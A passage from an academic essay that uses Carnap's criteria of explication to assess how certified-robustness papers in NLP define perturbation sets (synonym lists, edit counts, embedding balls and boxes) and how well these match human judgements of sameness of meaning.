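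Jia and colleagues developed this definition from a less exact one. In an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018), the source of the eight-neighbour rule, the attacker changes one word at a time and then recalculates the neighbours and probabilities for the altered text. Whether a change is allowed can therefore depend on earlier changes, and the attacker can change the same word repeatedly, say from "good" to "decent" and then to "passable". Jia and colleagues call the result a "hard-to-define attack surface". They base every list of substitutes on the original text and allow one substitution per position, so membership in the set no longer depends on the order of the changes. The language model therefore tests "picture" and "strangely" separately, each in an otherwise original sentence, and "The picture was strangely decent" enters the set without being tested as a whole.

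Jia and colleagues use a language model to filter the substitutions only when testing a classifier, and they train the classifier on the larger, unfiltered lists. Their paper therefore has two perturbation sets. They say which is which, but a phrase such as "robust to the substitutions of Jia and colleagues" could refer to either.

Other teams keep the formula but build the lists from other sources. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, take pairs of words from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filter them by part of speech. With their lists, a film that "fails loudly in execution" can become one that "fails aloud". Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, count two words as synonyms if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, with no limit on the number of synonyms per word. Cosine similarity measures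 how closely two word vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.

The eight-neighbour rule reappears in two papers on growth bounds, which are upper limits on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) defines a word's substitutes as its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, and Bouri and colleagues (2026) repeat the definition.

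| Work | Source of the substitutes | Limits on the lists or the text |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted word vectors | Eight neighbours, a distance limit and a language-model test |
| Huang and colleagues | Word pairs from PPDB | Matching part of speech; one to six substitutions per text in tests |
| Ye and colleagues | GloVe word vectors, counter-fitted | Cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
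| Bouri and Saoud; Bouri and colleagues | GloVe word vectors | Eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 |

Both growth-bound papers say they follow Jia and colleagues in these settings, but they measure distance in GloVe, a widely used embedding built from counts of which words occur near each other. They mention no adjustment to move opposites apart, and their stated definition has no language-model test. The same formula with the same number of neighbours therefore gives a different set. The distance limit of 0.5 is also meaningless without the scale of the vectors. If we doubled the length of every vector, each word's nearest neighbours would stay in the same order, but a neighbour at a distance of 0.4 would move to 0.8 and be excluded.

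The word "certified" is ambiguous in these papers too. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. In the results tables, both figures are accuracy under one particular attack, which searches for harmful substitutions in HowNet, a different lexical resource. The figures therefore reflect failed searches through one set of texts, whereas the definition requires a proof about a different set. The later paper also counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so its 90.7% can exceed the model's ordinary accuracy of 63.3%.

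Apart from such slips, synonym tables do well on explicitness and on avoiding vagueness. Given the vectors, the limits and the language model, a computer can decide for any two texts whether one belongs to the other's set. The tables do badly on fine distinctions, because the embedding supplies a distance for every pair of words but the definition uses it only to decide which words go on the list. After that, replacing "film" with "movie" and replacing "good" with "decent" count equally as permitted changes.

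### Sets that count changes

A definition can also count changed words without restricting the replacements to synonyms. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Ye and colleagues use it to state how many words an attacker may replace with synonyms, although their experiments allow the attacker to replace all of them. Without the synonym lists, the set for a limit of d contains all texts that differ from x in at most d words, whatever the new words are.

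Masking methods suit perturbation sets that limit the number of changed words. They repeatedly hide most of the words at random and take a vote over the classifier's predictions from the words left visible. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of those predictions are based entirely on unchanged ones. The sets are large even when the limit is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, "The film was surprisingly good" has 5 × 49,999 = 249,995 variants with one changed word, including "The film was surprisingly bad".

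Edit distance compares texts, even of different lengths, by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. "Robt" is one deletion away from "robot". "Rboot" is two replacements away, or one edit away in versions that count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit. A limit of one edit is therefore ambiguous unless the definition lists the permitted operations.

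Huang and colleagues also define a set of typing errors in which each letter can be replaced by only one other, a neighbour on an American keyboard. They report that the review "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 variants with up to three errors. A reader can check this by hand, since the review has 26 letters and so there are 26 ways to make one error, 325 ways to make two and 2,600 ways to make three. The team ran its classifier on all the variants and found that replacing "seen" with "sern" changed the label from negative to positive.

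Counting edits depends on fewer choices than any other construction. It requires fixing the allowed operations, the limit on changes and what counts as a word or character, but it needs no embedding or language model. It also ranks texts by the number of changes, which a plain list of synonyms does not. However, the ranking reflects spelling or word positions rather than meaning, so "great" and "bad" are both one word substitution away from "good".

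### Balls and cubes of fixed radius

Other definitions apply to a whole sentence's embedding. If x̂ is the embedding of x, the ball of radius ε around it is

{z : ‖x̂ − z‖ ≤ ε},

and S(x) consists of the texts whose embeddings fall inside. The double bars stand for a way of measuring distance, and the result depends on which one the author has in mind. Casadio and colleagues note that researchers commonly take the largest difference on any one coordinate as the distance, which turns the "ball" into a cube. In two dimensions with ε = 0.05, a text whose embedding differs from x̂ by 0.04 on both coordinates lies inside the cube. It lies outside the round ball, because its ordinary distance from the centre is about 0.057. The gap widens with the number of dimensions. In a hundred dimensions, the corners of the cube are ten times as far from its centre as the middle of each face.

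Once an author has named the embedding, the distance and the radius, anyone can decide whether a text belongs to the set by computing its embedding and checking whether it falls inside the ball. There is no general way to get from the region back to the texts, and Casadio and colleagues point out that people therefore have difficulty understanding which sentences a region captures. Unlike the 36 versions of the film review, the texts in a ball cannot be listed. The ball still meets Carnap's criterion, which requires only that the rules decide individual cases. But an author who cannot look through all the texts in a set is less likely to notice that it contains the wrong ones.

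Distance in an embedding varies continuously, so it could in principle support finer distinctions than a list or a count of words. But it cannot distinguish sentences that have the same embedding. Casadio and colleagues left changes of capitalisation out of their experiments because such changes do not affect the sentence's representation. "Are you Polish?" and "Are you polish?" would then be the same point, and no radius could separate them.

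### Boxes around machine-written rewordings

Casadio and colleagues propose building the set from rewordings instead of a radius. They generate b altered versions of a sentence s, embed these together with s, and take the smallest box that contains all the points. On each coordinate, the box runs from the lowest value among the points to the highest. Suppose a sentence and two rewordings have the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.6 on the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 on the second. It includes the corner (0.6, 0.9), although none of the three sentences has that embedding.

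The altered versions come from rules that change letters or words, or from a language model. Six word-level changes to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" give seven points, counting the original. To get whole-sentence rewordings, the team asked Vicuna to "Rephrase this sentence 5 times". From "How long will I be contagious?" it produced "Will I be contagious for long?" and "How many years will I be contagious?"

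Once the points are fixed, the box is as exact as a cube, but the recipe for producing it is less exact. The rules alter a sentence at a random position, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Two people who followed the recipe would usually get different boxes, so it fails the practical test of explicitness. The team's notation obscures this randomness by writing each of the b altered versions of a sentence s as P(s). If P were an ordinary mathematical function, all b versions would be the same sentence.

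Publishing the generated sentences, or the coordinates of the box, and treating them as the definition would remove the ambiguity. The ambiguity does not affect a certificate's proof, because the certificate already refers to one particular box, but it does affect more general statements, such as "the classifier is robust to Vicuna's rewordings of s". Even with a fixed sequence of rewordings, the result depends on how many are used, because each additional rewording either enlarges the box or leaves it unchanged.

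Casadio and colleagues also shrink boxes to exclude sentences that belong to another class. They move one side of the box past the unwanted sentence by a margin of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In exact arithmetic, this puts the sentence outside the box. But computers usually round such numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding the margin to a coordinate of 0.3 gives 0.3 again. The sentence then lies on the boundary, which the definition of the box counts as inside.

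### The chain from "good" to "mediocre"

Contradiction is harder to assess, because it depends on what someone requires of the classifier as well as on the set. Take four versions of a short review, in which the plot is good, decent, passable or mediocre. Suppose for illustration that the four adjectives lie on a line in the embedding at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, that the distance limit is 0.5, and that the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The sets are then:

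- S(good) = {good, decent}
- S(decent) = {good, decent, passable}
- S(passable) = {decent, passable, mediocre}
- S(mediocre) = {passable, mediocre}

Nearness within a fixed distance is symmetric, so if "decent" is near "good", then "good" is near "decent". It is not transitive, because "good" is near "decent" and "decent" is near "passable", but "good" and "passable" are 0.8 apart, which is too far to count as near.

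A cap on the number of neighbours also destroys the symmetry. Suppose the cap is eight, and eight other words lie closer to "passable" than "mediocre" does, while "mediocre" has few words around it. "Passable" is then among the eight nearest neighbours of "mediocre", but "mediocre" is not among those of "passable". A certificate for a review with "mediocre" would therefore cover the version with "passable", but not the reverse. This is odd for a relation meant to replace sameness of meaning, which is symmetric.

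Ye and colleagues avoid this by having no cap, and they state symmetry as an assumption, which their proof uses. The classifier they certify takes a vote over copies of the text in which random words replace the originals, and the proof requires any two synonyms to have equally long lists of replacements. To build a word's list, they collect every word that a chain of synonyms connects to it and keep at most the 100 most similar. When synonymy is symmetric, two synonyms are connected to exactly the same words, so their lists have the same length. The chains affect only how the classifier votes, and the set S(x) still contains only direct synonyms.

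Trouble begins if someone requires constancy everywhere, so that f(x′) = f(x) for every text x and every x′ in S(x). Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a chain in which each text belongs to the set of the one before it. Then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ),

and the classifier must give the two ends of the chain the same label. In the example, it has to treat the good plot and the mediocre one alike. The lack of symmetry does not help, because equality holds in both directions and one link between neighbouring texts is enough.

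Jia and colleagues measured how far such chains reach. They considered making a classifier robust by treating all neighbouring words as the same word, which would merge all words connected by a chain. One group would have contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the other words, 24,389 had no neighbours. Counter-fitting moves opposites apart, but it leaves enough words between them to form a chain.

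Any two points in an embedding space can be joined by a series of steps no longer than ε, however small ε is. A network that is constant on every ball of radius ε is therefore constant on the whole space. If the limit is one changed word, any two five-word texts are at most five steps apart.

The requirement is still consistent by itself, because a classifier that gives every text the same label meets it. A contradiction appears when someone also requires correct labels at both ends of a chain and those labels differ. Philosophers call this pattern the paradox of the heap, and it arises when people treat closeness as sameness. For example, if removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

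### When certificates conflict

Certificates avoid the paradox because each applies to a single starting text. A certificate for the good plot covers "good" and "decent", but does not require starting again from "decent". Suppose the classifier calls the good and decent plots positive and the passable and mediocre ones negative. It can then have certificates for both ends of the chain, since S(good) and S(mediocre) have no text in common. It cannot have one for "decent" or "passable", because the set for each includes the other, which has the opposite label.

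Two certificates for different labels conflict exactly when their sets overlap. If a text z belongs to both S(x) and S(y), the certificates require f(z) = f(x) and f(z) = f(y), which is impossible when f(x) and f(y) differ. A sound verifier will therefore never issue both. The sets themselves remain consistent, but some texts near the classifier's boundary get no certificate.

If people label the review with the "decent" plot positive and the one with the "mediocre" plot negative, no classifier can be certified correct on both, because the "passable" version belongs to both perturbation sets. Such conflicts are probably rare for long texts, because two reviews have overlapping synonym sets only if they contain the same number of words and their lists share a word at every position. Two balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are within 2ε of each other.

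A conflict can also arise inside one region. Casadio and colleagues warn that their shrinking procedure may leave altered versions of an unwanted sentence in the box. If the network classifies those versions correctly, nobody can verify the box, because the network gives two different answers within it.

By Brun's standard, the constructions are free of contradiction as long as people use them for single certificates. But they do not behave like sameness of meaning, which is transitive under Carnap's definitions. If one expression has the same intension as a second, and the second has the same intension as a third, then the first has the same intension as the third. Perturbation sets behave more like "close in meaning", which people do not expect to hold between the two ends of a long chain. A certificate's author could avoid the mismatch by claiming robustness to texts close in meaning to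 x, which is a weaker but more accurate claim.

### A place in a system of concepts

Perturbation sets are defined using distances, intervals, probabilities and counts of edits, and a verifier needs a region or set defined in such terms before it can prove anything about a network. This connects the definitions firmly to the mathematics of verification, and Carnap valued this kind of connection in Frege's definition.

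The perturbation sets are much more loosely connected to the study of language. Dictionaries and linguists distinguish the senses of a word, but the neighbours N(w) belong to a spelling. "Film" has the same neighbours in "a film of oil" as in "a film about Paris", and only a test of the context, such as the language model of Jia and colleagues, can tell the two uses apart. The filter of Huang and colleagues can separate the noun "film" from the verb, but not the two noun senses from each other. Distributional semantics, which studies meaning through the contexts in which words occur, does use distances between word vectors, but nothing in it justifies a cutoff at the eighth neighbour. The sets therefore meet Carnap's demand for connectedness with respect to the theory of networks, but only partly with respect to the theory of meaning.

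### Exact rules and arbitrary numbers

Jia and colleagues took the figure of eight neighbours from Alzantot and colleagues, and the growth-bound papers took it from Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues had some evidence for the original rules, since people had judged that texts altered under those rules kept their labels. That evidence does not automatically extend to eight neighbours in another embedding. Alzantot and colleagues examined only one word on either side of a substitute because their language model was slow, and Jia and colleagues extended this to six words with a faster one.

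Small changes in these numbers can greatly change the size of the perturbation set. Allowing a ninth substitute at every position would raise the number of versions of a ten-word text from about 3.5 billion to 10 billion.

Different measures of distance also draw the line in different places. If all word vectors have length 1, the distance between two of them and their cosine similarity c satisfy

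distance² = 2 − 2c.

For word vectors of unit length, the minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 that Ye and colleagues use corresponds to a maximum Euclidean distance of about 0.63. The distance limit of 0.5 in the growth-bound papers corresponds to a minimum similarity of 0.875. Two words with a similarity of 0.85 would therefore be synonyms by the first definition but not the second, even in the same embedding. Both definitions are exact, but none of the papers justifies its cutoff by what the words mean.

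Some parameters in these papers do not affect the perturbation set. When Ye and colleagues varied the maximum length of the lists used for voting, certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 65.58% with 20 words to 81.16% with 100 and fell to 65.13% with 1,000. These results can be compared because S(x) was the same throughout. Changing the number of synonyms or the radius changes the set, and a higher certified accuracy may then mean only that the set has become smaller.

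Carnap accepted that explications contain conventions, so an arbitrary cutoff does not count against a set's exactness. But such cutoffs show how little exactness can establish. For example, let S(x) be the set of all texts with the same number of letters as x. This rule is explicit, unambiguous and not vague, and unlike the sets in use, it is both symmetric and transitive. But it counts "You've seen them a million times" as a rewording of "The film was surprisingly good", because both have 26 letters.

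## How closely do the sets match what readers count as the same meaning?

Carnap's similarity criterion excludes rules such as the one that counts letters. To apply it, let R(x) be the set of texts that competent readers accept as having the same content as x. In the running example, x is "The film was surprisingly good". R(x) includes "The film was strangely good", although that sentence suggests that something about the film was odd. It does not include "I didn't expect to like this film, but I did", which reports much the same experience as x.

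One can express over-inclusion and under-inclusion as shares:

over-inclusion = texts in S(x) that readers reject ÷ all texts in S(x)

under-inclusion = texts in R(x) that S(x) omits ÷ all texts in R(x)

A strict reader might accept only the six texts that are isomorphic to the original, which would make over-inclusion 30 out of 36, or 83%. A lenient reader who objects only to "strangely" rejects 12 texts, or 33%. Researchers can estimate over-inclusion by drawing texts from S(x) and showing them to people. Under-inclusion is harder to measure because nobody can list R(x), so most of the evidence concerns over-inclusion.

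### Synonyms, one word at a time

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that an attack had replaced in news stories and looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, as Jia and colleagues did. They then compared the neighbours with WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 neighbours were synonyms in the sense that the story required. Another 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. Counter-fitting had kept out all antonyms, but about 27 of the 30 neighbours were neither synonyms nor other forms of the original word.

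The lists of Jia and colleagues stop at eight neighbours, and closer neighbours are presumably better. WordNet is also a strict standard, since readers may accept a replacement that it does not list. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 whether a replacement preserved the meaning. For each of four attacks, the workers saw 100 replacements as bare pairs of words and another 100 with some of the surrounding text. One of the attacks, TextFooler, takes its replacements from the counter-fitted embedding. In context, 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree".

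Another attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of the word the text uses. Its replacements averaged 3.83 as bare pairs but 2.70 in context. Chiang and Lee give the example of the review "I highly recommend it", where "recommend" means to praise. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense, but PWWS may also pick "urge" or "advocate", which WordNet lists for the sense of pushing for something. Of 26,600 replacements by PWWS, 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% in a wrong one.

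Errors in single words accumulate. If readers accept a share p of replacements, and replacements are good or bad independently of each other, readers accept a text with i replacements with probability pⁱ. For p = 0.24, the probability is about 6% for two replacements and about 1% for three. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the numbers of words that the attacks had changed and estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning. They considered this estimate optimistic, because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once even if each is acceptable alone. But assuming independence can also make the estimate too pessimistic, because if bad replacements cluster in some texts, more of the other texts are free of them.

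*Double Perturbation* (2021) gives direct evidence that the effects of synonym substitutions accumulate. It reports that a substitution left readers' judgement of the sentiment unchanged in 85% of original texts, but in only 71% of texts that earlier substitutions had already altered.

### Audits of whole texts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that earlier surveys had asked the wrong question, because people asked whether two long texts are "similar" will say yes if only a few words differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler, which in one review turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", averaged 3.28. The attack by Alzantot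 and colleagues, from which Jia and colleagues took the eight-neighbour rule, averaged 2.70.

The team then looked for thresholds that matched readers' judgements and arrived at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between exchanged words and 0.98 between sentences. With these limits and a grammar checker, the average ratings on three collections of reviews rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack's success rate fell from at least 85% to at most 14%. By this standard, the minimum of 0.8 that Ye and colleagues use to define synonyms is too low. Hauser and colleagues object that the stricter thresholds also discard replacements that their crowd workers had accepted, so a set built with these thresholds would be less over-inclusive but more under-inclusive.

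The most alarming figure comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a test collection built by running attacks on several standard language tasks. The paper reports that around 90% of the resulting texts either changed the meaning or misled annotators, but its account of the filtering supports a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, because the attack did not work on other models or had changed too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label from the original. Annotators therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the texts they read.

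Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. Readers gave 72% of the altered texts the correct label. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks did not cause all of the remaining 28%.

One of the nine attacks, which the survey calls FGA, comes from the certification paper by Jia and colleagues, so its results bear most directly on a certified set. Readers labelled 84% of its texts correctly, not significantly different from the 89% for unaltered texts. They also rated whether the meaning had survived, as "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4). FGA averaged 2.67, between "somehow" and "almost". This was the highest score of the nine attacks, which averaged 2.11 overall.

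These audits use texts that fooled a classifier rather than random members of the perturbation sets. A substitution that really alters the meaning can justify a different output, so this selection probably makes over-inclusion look worse than it is among texts with equally few changes. However, FGA changes at most 20% of the words, whereas the set that Jia and colleagues certify allows a change at every position that has a substitute. If every word had eight substitutes, a randomly chosen member would differ from the original in eight words out of nine on average. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers' ratings of meaning fell as the number of changed words rose, so a typical member of the full set may be further from the original in meaning than the texts in the survey.

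### Two annotators and 290 pairs

Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of sentences, 160 from the robot-question data and 130 from the medical data. The annotators rated meaning on a scale up to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3. They also judged the label, for which they could answer "unsure". The table gives the first annotator's result before the second's.

| Data and source of the rewording | Pairs | Label still correct | Meaning rated 3 or 4 |
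|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, fixed rules | 110 | 88% / 85% | 86% / 84% |
| Robot questions, Vicuna | 50 | 78% / 70% | 74% / 76% |
| Medical queries, fixed rules | 80 | 90% / 98% | 96% / 80% |
| Medical queries, Vicuna | 50 | 88% / 74% | 74% / 70% |

The rules preserved the label more often than Vicuna did, although they often introduced errors and Vicuna's sentences were almost all grammatical. The rules make small mechanical changes, such as deleting a letter or repeating a word. A language model that rewrites the whole sentence has more chances to change the meaning.

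The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters always give the same rating and close to 0 when their ratings are unrelated. Agreement on meaning was moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69. Agreement on labels was only 0.29. Part of the reason is that two annotators who each accepted 85% of the labels at random would agree on about 75% of the pairs, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The team also reports that the robot-question labels were ambiguous, so the annotators may have applied different standards.

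The question about a computer that feels emotions was one rewording that kept the original's meaning but not its label. Morris and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a classifier sorts passages into modern and early modern English. It should change its answer when "wherefore" replaces "why", although the two words mean the same.

### The cosine filter

Annotators are slow, so Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter. It keeps a rewording if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's exceeds 0.6.

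Whether a rewording passes the filter depends on the embedding model. Of 12,223 Vicuna rewordings of robot questions, 67% passed with the smallest of three embedding models and 82% with the largest. The filter is usually more lenient than the annotators. It passed 91% to 93% of Vicuna's medical rewordings, while the two annotators gave 74% and 70% of their sample a 3 or 4 for meaning. Vicuna's robot questions are an exception, since the filter with the smallest model passed a smaller share than either annotator did. Even if the percentages were similar, the filter and the annotators could have accepted different sentences.

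Chiang and Lee's experiments help explain why a similarity threshold of 0.6 is lenient. They replaced between one and ten words of a news text with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new text and the original. Similarity fell at about the same rate for antonyms as for synonyms, and it stayed above roughly 0.8 even with random common words. The embedding models respond mainly to how many words two sentences share, so a threshold of 0.6 would let through many texts with the opposite meaning. The value of 0.98 that Morris and colleagues derived from readers' ratings is far stricter. As angles between embeddings, the two thresholds are about 53 and 11 degrees, though the teams used different models, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

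The filter also relies on the assumption it would need to test, that sentences close together in the embedding space have the same meaning. If the embedding wrongly places two sentences close together, the filter will accept the pair, and a region of that space may contain both for the same reason.

### Sentences of the wrong class inside a region

For sets defined as regions of an embedding space, Casadio and colleagues propose a measure called embedding error:

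embedding error = regions that contain at least one sentence of another class ÷ all regions.

They illustrate the danger with "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna reworded as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the rewording fell inside a verified region around the original, the classifier would be guaranteed to treat it as asking whether the listener is human, though it no longer asks that.

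The measured error was small. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 regions for the robot questions (0.09%) contained a sentence of the other class. None of the 989 medical regions did. The count seems to cover only certified regions, because it differs between networks tested on the same regions. In the worst case, the verifier had certified about 22% of the regions, or some 744, so the error rate would still be only 0.4%.

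Some of the errors come from doubtful data. In the robot-question collection, "are robot you you a" is in the negative class because it is ungrammatical, but the word-shuffling rules produce similar strings from genuine questions. The errors also include the question about a computer with feelings, whose original version is in the negative class.

Embedding error, however, does not measure the problem that the annotators found. To calculate it, the team altered questions of the other class and checked whether the results fell inside the regions. If Vicuna reworded a robot question so that it was no longer a robot question, the result would not count as an error, although the box is built to contain it. In the annotators' sample, 70% to 78% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions kept the label. If the errors were independent, only 17% to 29% of boxes built from five such rewordings would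 be free of a lost or doubtful label. Errors in rewordings of the same question are probably correlated, so the true share may be higher, but an embedding error of 0.09% does not show that the boxes contain only the right questions. The measure also does not count sentences that have the right label but a different meaning.

### Rewordings that the sets leave out

A substitution set contains only texts with the same number of words as the original. "Are you a Robot?" has four words and "Am I speaking with a person?" has six, so neither can be in the other's set, whatever synonyms are allowed. A rewording that moves a word also falls outside the set unless the synonym lists allow the new word at each position.

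Readers accept rewordings of whole sentences as having the same meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that human annotators checked about 1,250 paraphrases of mathematical problems and factual questions, each already approved by several automatic judges. On every dataset, the annotators agreed that the meaning was the same in more than 92% of cases. Equivalence is easier to judge for mathematical problems than for film reviews, because readers can check whether two versions of a problem lead to the same calculation. Still, a large part of R(x) lies outside any set of one-for-one substitutions.

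The boxes of Casadio and colleagues can include texts of any length. With their best network, the verified regions contained 71% of a sample of new medical rewordings but only 22% of the robot-question rewordings. The sample came from the same rules and language model as the boxes, so the regions might well contain a smaller share of users' own rewordings.

### Language models as judges

Since 2025, many teams have used language models to decide whether two texts mean the same. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. It labelled 74% of word-level edits, which included typing errors, dropped words and synonyms, as preserving meaning. It gave the same label to a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", although "Paris" was probably no longer the answer.

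In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated rewordings of the instructions for software tools. One rewording replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a program that should receive 3 might receive 9. Yet GPT-5.4 gave none of the 50 sampled rewordings of this type a score of 2 or lower out of 5, the range for a shifted or broken intent.

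Judges can also be too strict. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compares two language-model judges with human labels on 529 edits of restaurant reviews. The judges rejected half of the edits that were correct by those labels, partly because of clumsy wording and changes in meaning that the labels did not cover. When the researchers planted changes to minor facts in other texts, the judges accepted between 52% and 88% of them. The judges' instructions allowed minor changes, and some of the planted changes were trivial.

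Some of these verdicts may result more from an unclear question than from poor judgment. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often accepted paraphrases so abstract that they resembled riddles, and that the usual definition of a paraphrase was too broad for reliable automatic checking. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) lists "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that". A speaker could use either sentence to decline a request, so they may share an intent, but only the second says that the speaker cannot help. Asking a model about "the same meaning" without choosing between intent and content skips Carnap's first step, which is to clarify the concept in question.

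### Agreement in most cases

Carnap asked for agreement in most cases, not all, so a few odd members do not disqualify a perturbation set. The cases could include every text that the lists can generate or only those that somebody might write. These two groups differ because most of the permitted versions of a film review combine so many substitutions that nobody will ever write them.

Carnap meant cases in which people have already used the concept, which favours counting rewordings that people write or read. By that standard, "The picture was strangely decent" matters little. The absence of "I didn't expect to like this film, but I did" matters more, because that sentence is an ordinary way of saying the same thing. An attacker looks for any text that fools the classifier, so would weigh the cases differently.

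Substitution sets come close to Carnap's standard if the test is whether readers still assign the same label, since they labelled the FGA texts almost as well as unaltered ones. But the explicandum is sameness of content, and readers' average rating for that was between "somehow" and "almost", which is weak even for texts with few changes. These sets also exclude every rewording that changes the sentence's length, so they probably miss most of the rewordings that people would say have the same meaning. The boxes do better on the medical data, where they contained most of the sampled rewordings, than on the robot questions, where most fell outside.

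Carnap also allowed large departures from ordinary usage if they had some benefit, as excluding whales from "fish" did. One can test a departure in a perturbation set by asking what would be lost by removing it. Leaving out rewordings with a different structure allows a few short lists to describe an enormous set, and a proof can make use of that. Some over-inclusion is justified for the same reason. Suppose a reader accepts "strangely good" and "surprisingly decent" but not "strangely decent". Excluding only that combination would require an exception, and the set could no longer be defined by a separate list for each word.

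Substituting "urge" for "recommend" in a film review has no such justification. It is simply an error, as are most substitutions in the wrong sense. Deleting it leaves the form of the definition unchanged, and any certificate for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. A higher similarity threshold would not reliably remove these errors. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity between word vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from those in a wrong one. Cosine similarity scored 0.63, where a random guess would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. People could correct the lists by hand, but with eight neighbours for each of 50,000 words, they would have up to 400,000 pairs to check, many of them in context. Automatic lists avoid this work, but that practical advantage is not the kind of gain that justified excluding whales.

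### When readers disagree

Competent readers do not all agree, although R(x) has so far stood for their judgement as if they did. Wang and colleagues found that agreement on labels for altered film reviews averaged 0.26 before filtering, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that native speakers gave lower ratings for preserved meaning than people with limited English. A set could therefore be more over-inclusive for one group of customers than for another.

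Even for a single reader, the share of changes that count as preserving meaning depends on the cutoff. Casadio and colleagues' second annotator gave 84% of the rule-based changes to robot questions a 3 or 4 for meaning, but only 49% a 4, "exactly the same meaning". Averages can also hide disagreement between readers, since a mean of 3 on a five-point scale can come from ten people who were all unsure, or from five who strongly agreed and five who strongly disagreed.

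Carnap's zone of vagueness, between the cases a speaker accepts and those the speaker rejects, suggests a way to handle this. One can likewise sort texts into those that nearly all readers in a group accept, those that nearly all reject, and those that are contested. A text inside S(x) would then count as over-inclusion only if nearly all readers reject it, and a text outside S(x) would count as under-inclusion only if nearly all accept it. Contested texts would count as neither, because ordinary usage has not settled them and an explication may decide them either way. Wang and colleagues' rule of four votes out of five is one possible cutoff for "nearly all", though like any cutoff it is a convention.

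Language models are poorly suited to finding the texts that readers disagree about. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can hide disagreement among people. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about judgements of grammar. If a model follows the intended label more closely than people do, its answers will not show where people depart from that label.

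A narrower question can reduce the disagreement. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators judged whether differently worded instructions set the same task, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Some of the disagreement over "same meaning" may therefore be about which kind of sameness is meant. Readers who disagree about whether "strangely good" means "surprisingly good" might still agree that both reviewers liked the film, which is the label, without agreeing that the reviews have the same content.

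## What proofs and predictions do the sets make possible?

A perturbation set that departs from what readers accept can make up for it by being fruitful. Carnap measured fruitfulness by the universal statements a concept helps people formulate, which are theorems for logical concepts and empirical laws for empirical concepts. Shepherd and Justus, in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, note that Carnap's account of explication covered only these two kinds of concept.

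Perturbation sets could be fruitful by yielding either theorems or empirical laws. Whether "The picture was strangely decent" belongs to S(x) follows from the lists T(i) alone. Once a network's weights are fixed, one can also calculate whether it gives every text in S(x) the same label, so a certificate belongs with the theorems. But people who rely on certificates want to know how the classifier will treat wordings that customers think up themselves. They cannot calculate that from S(x) and would need an empirical law connecting certificates with behaviour outside the set.

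### Putting the permitted words in a box

In 2019, Huang et al. and Jia et al. adapted a proof method called interval bound propagation from image recognition to text. Jia et al.'s version encloses the embeddings of the permitted words at each position in the smallest possible box. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every value the network could produce.

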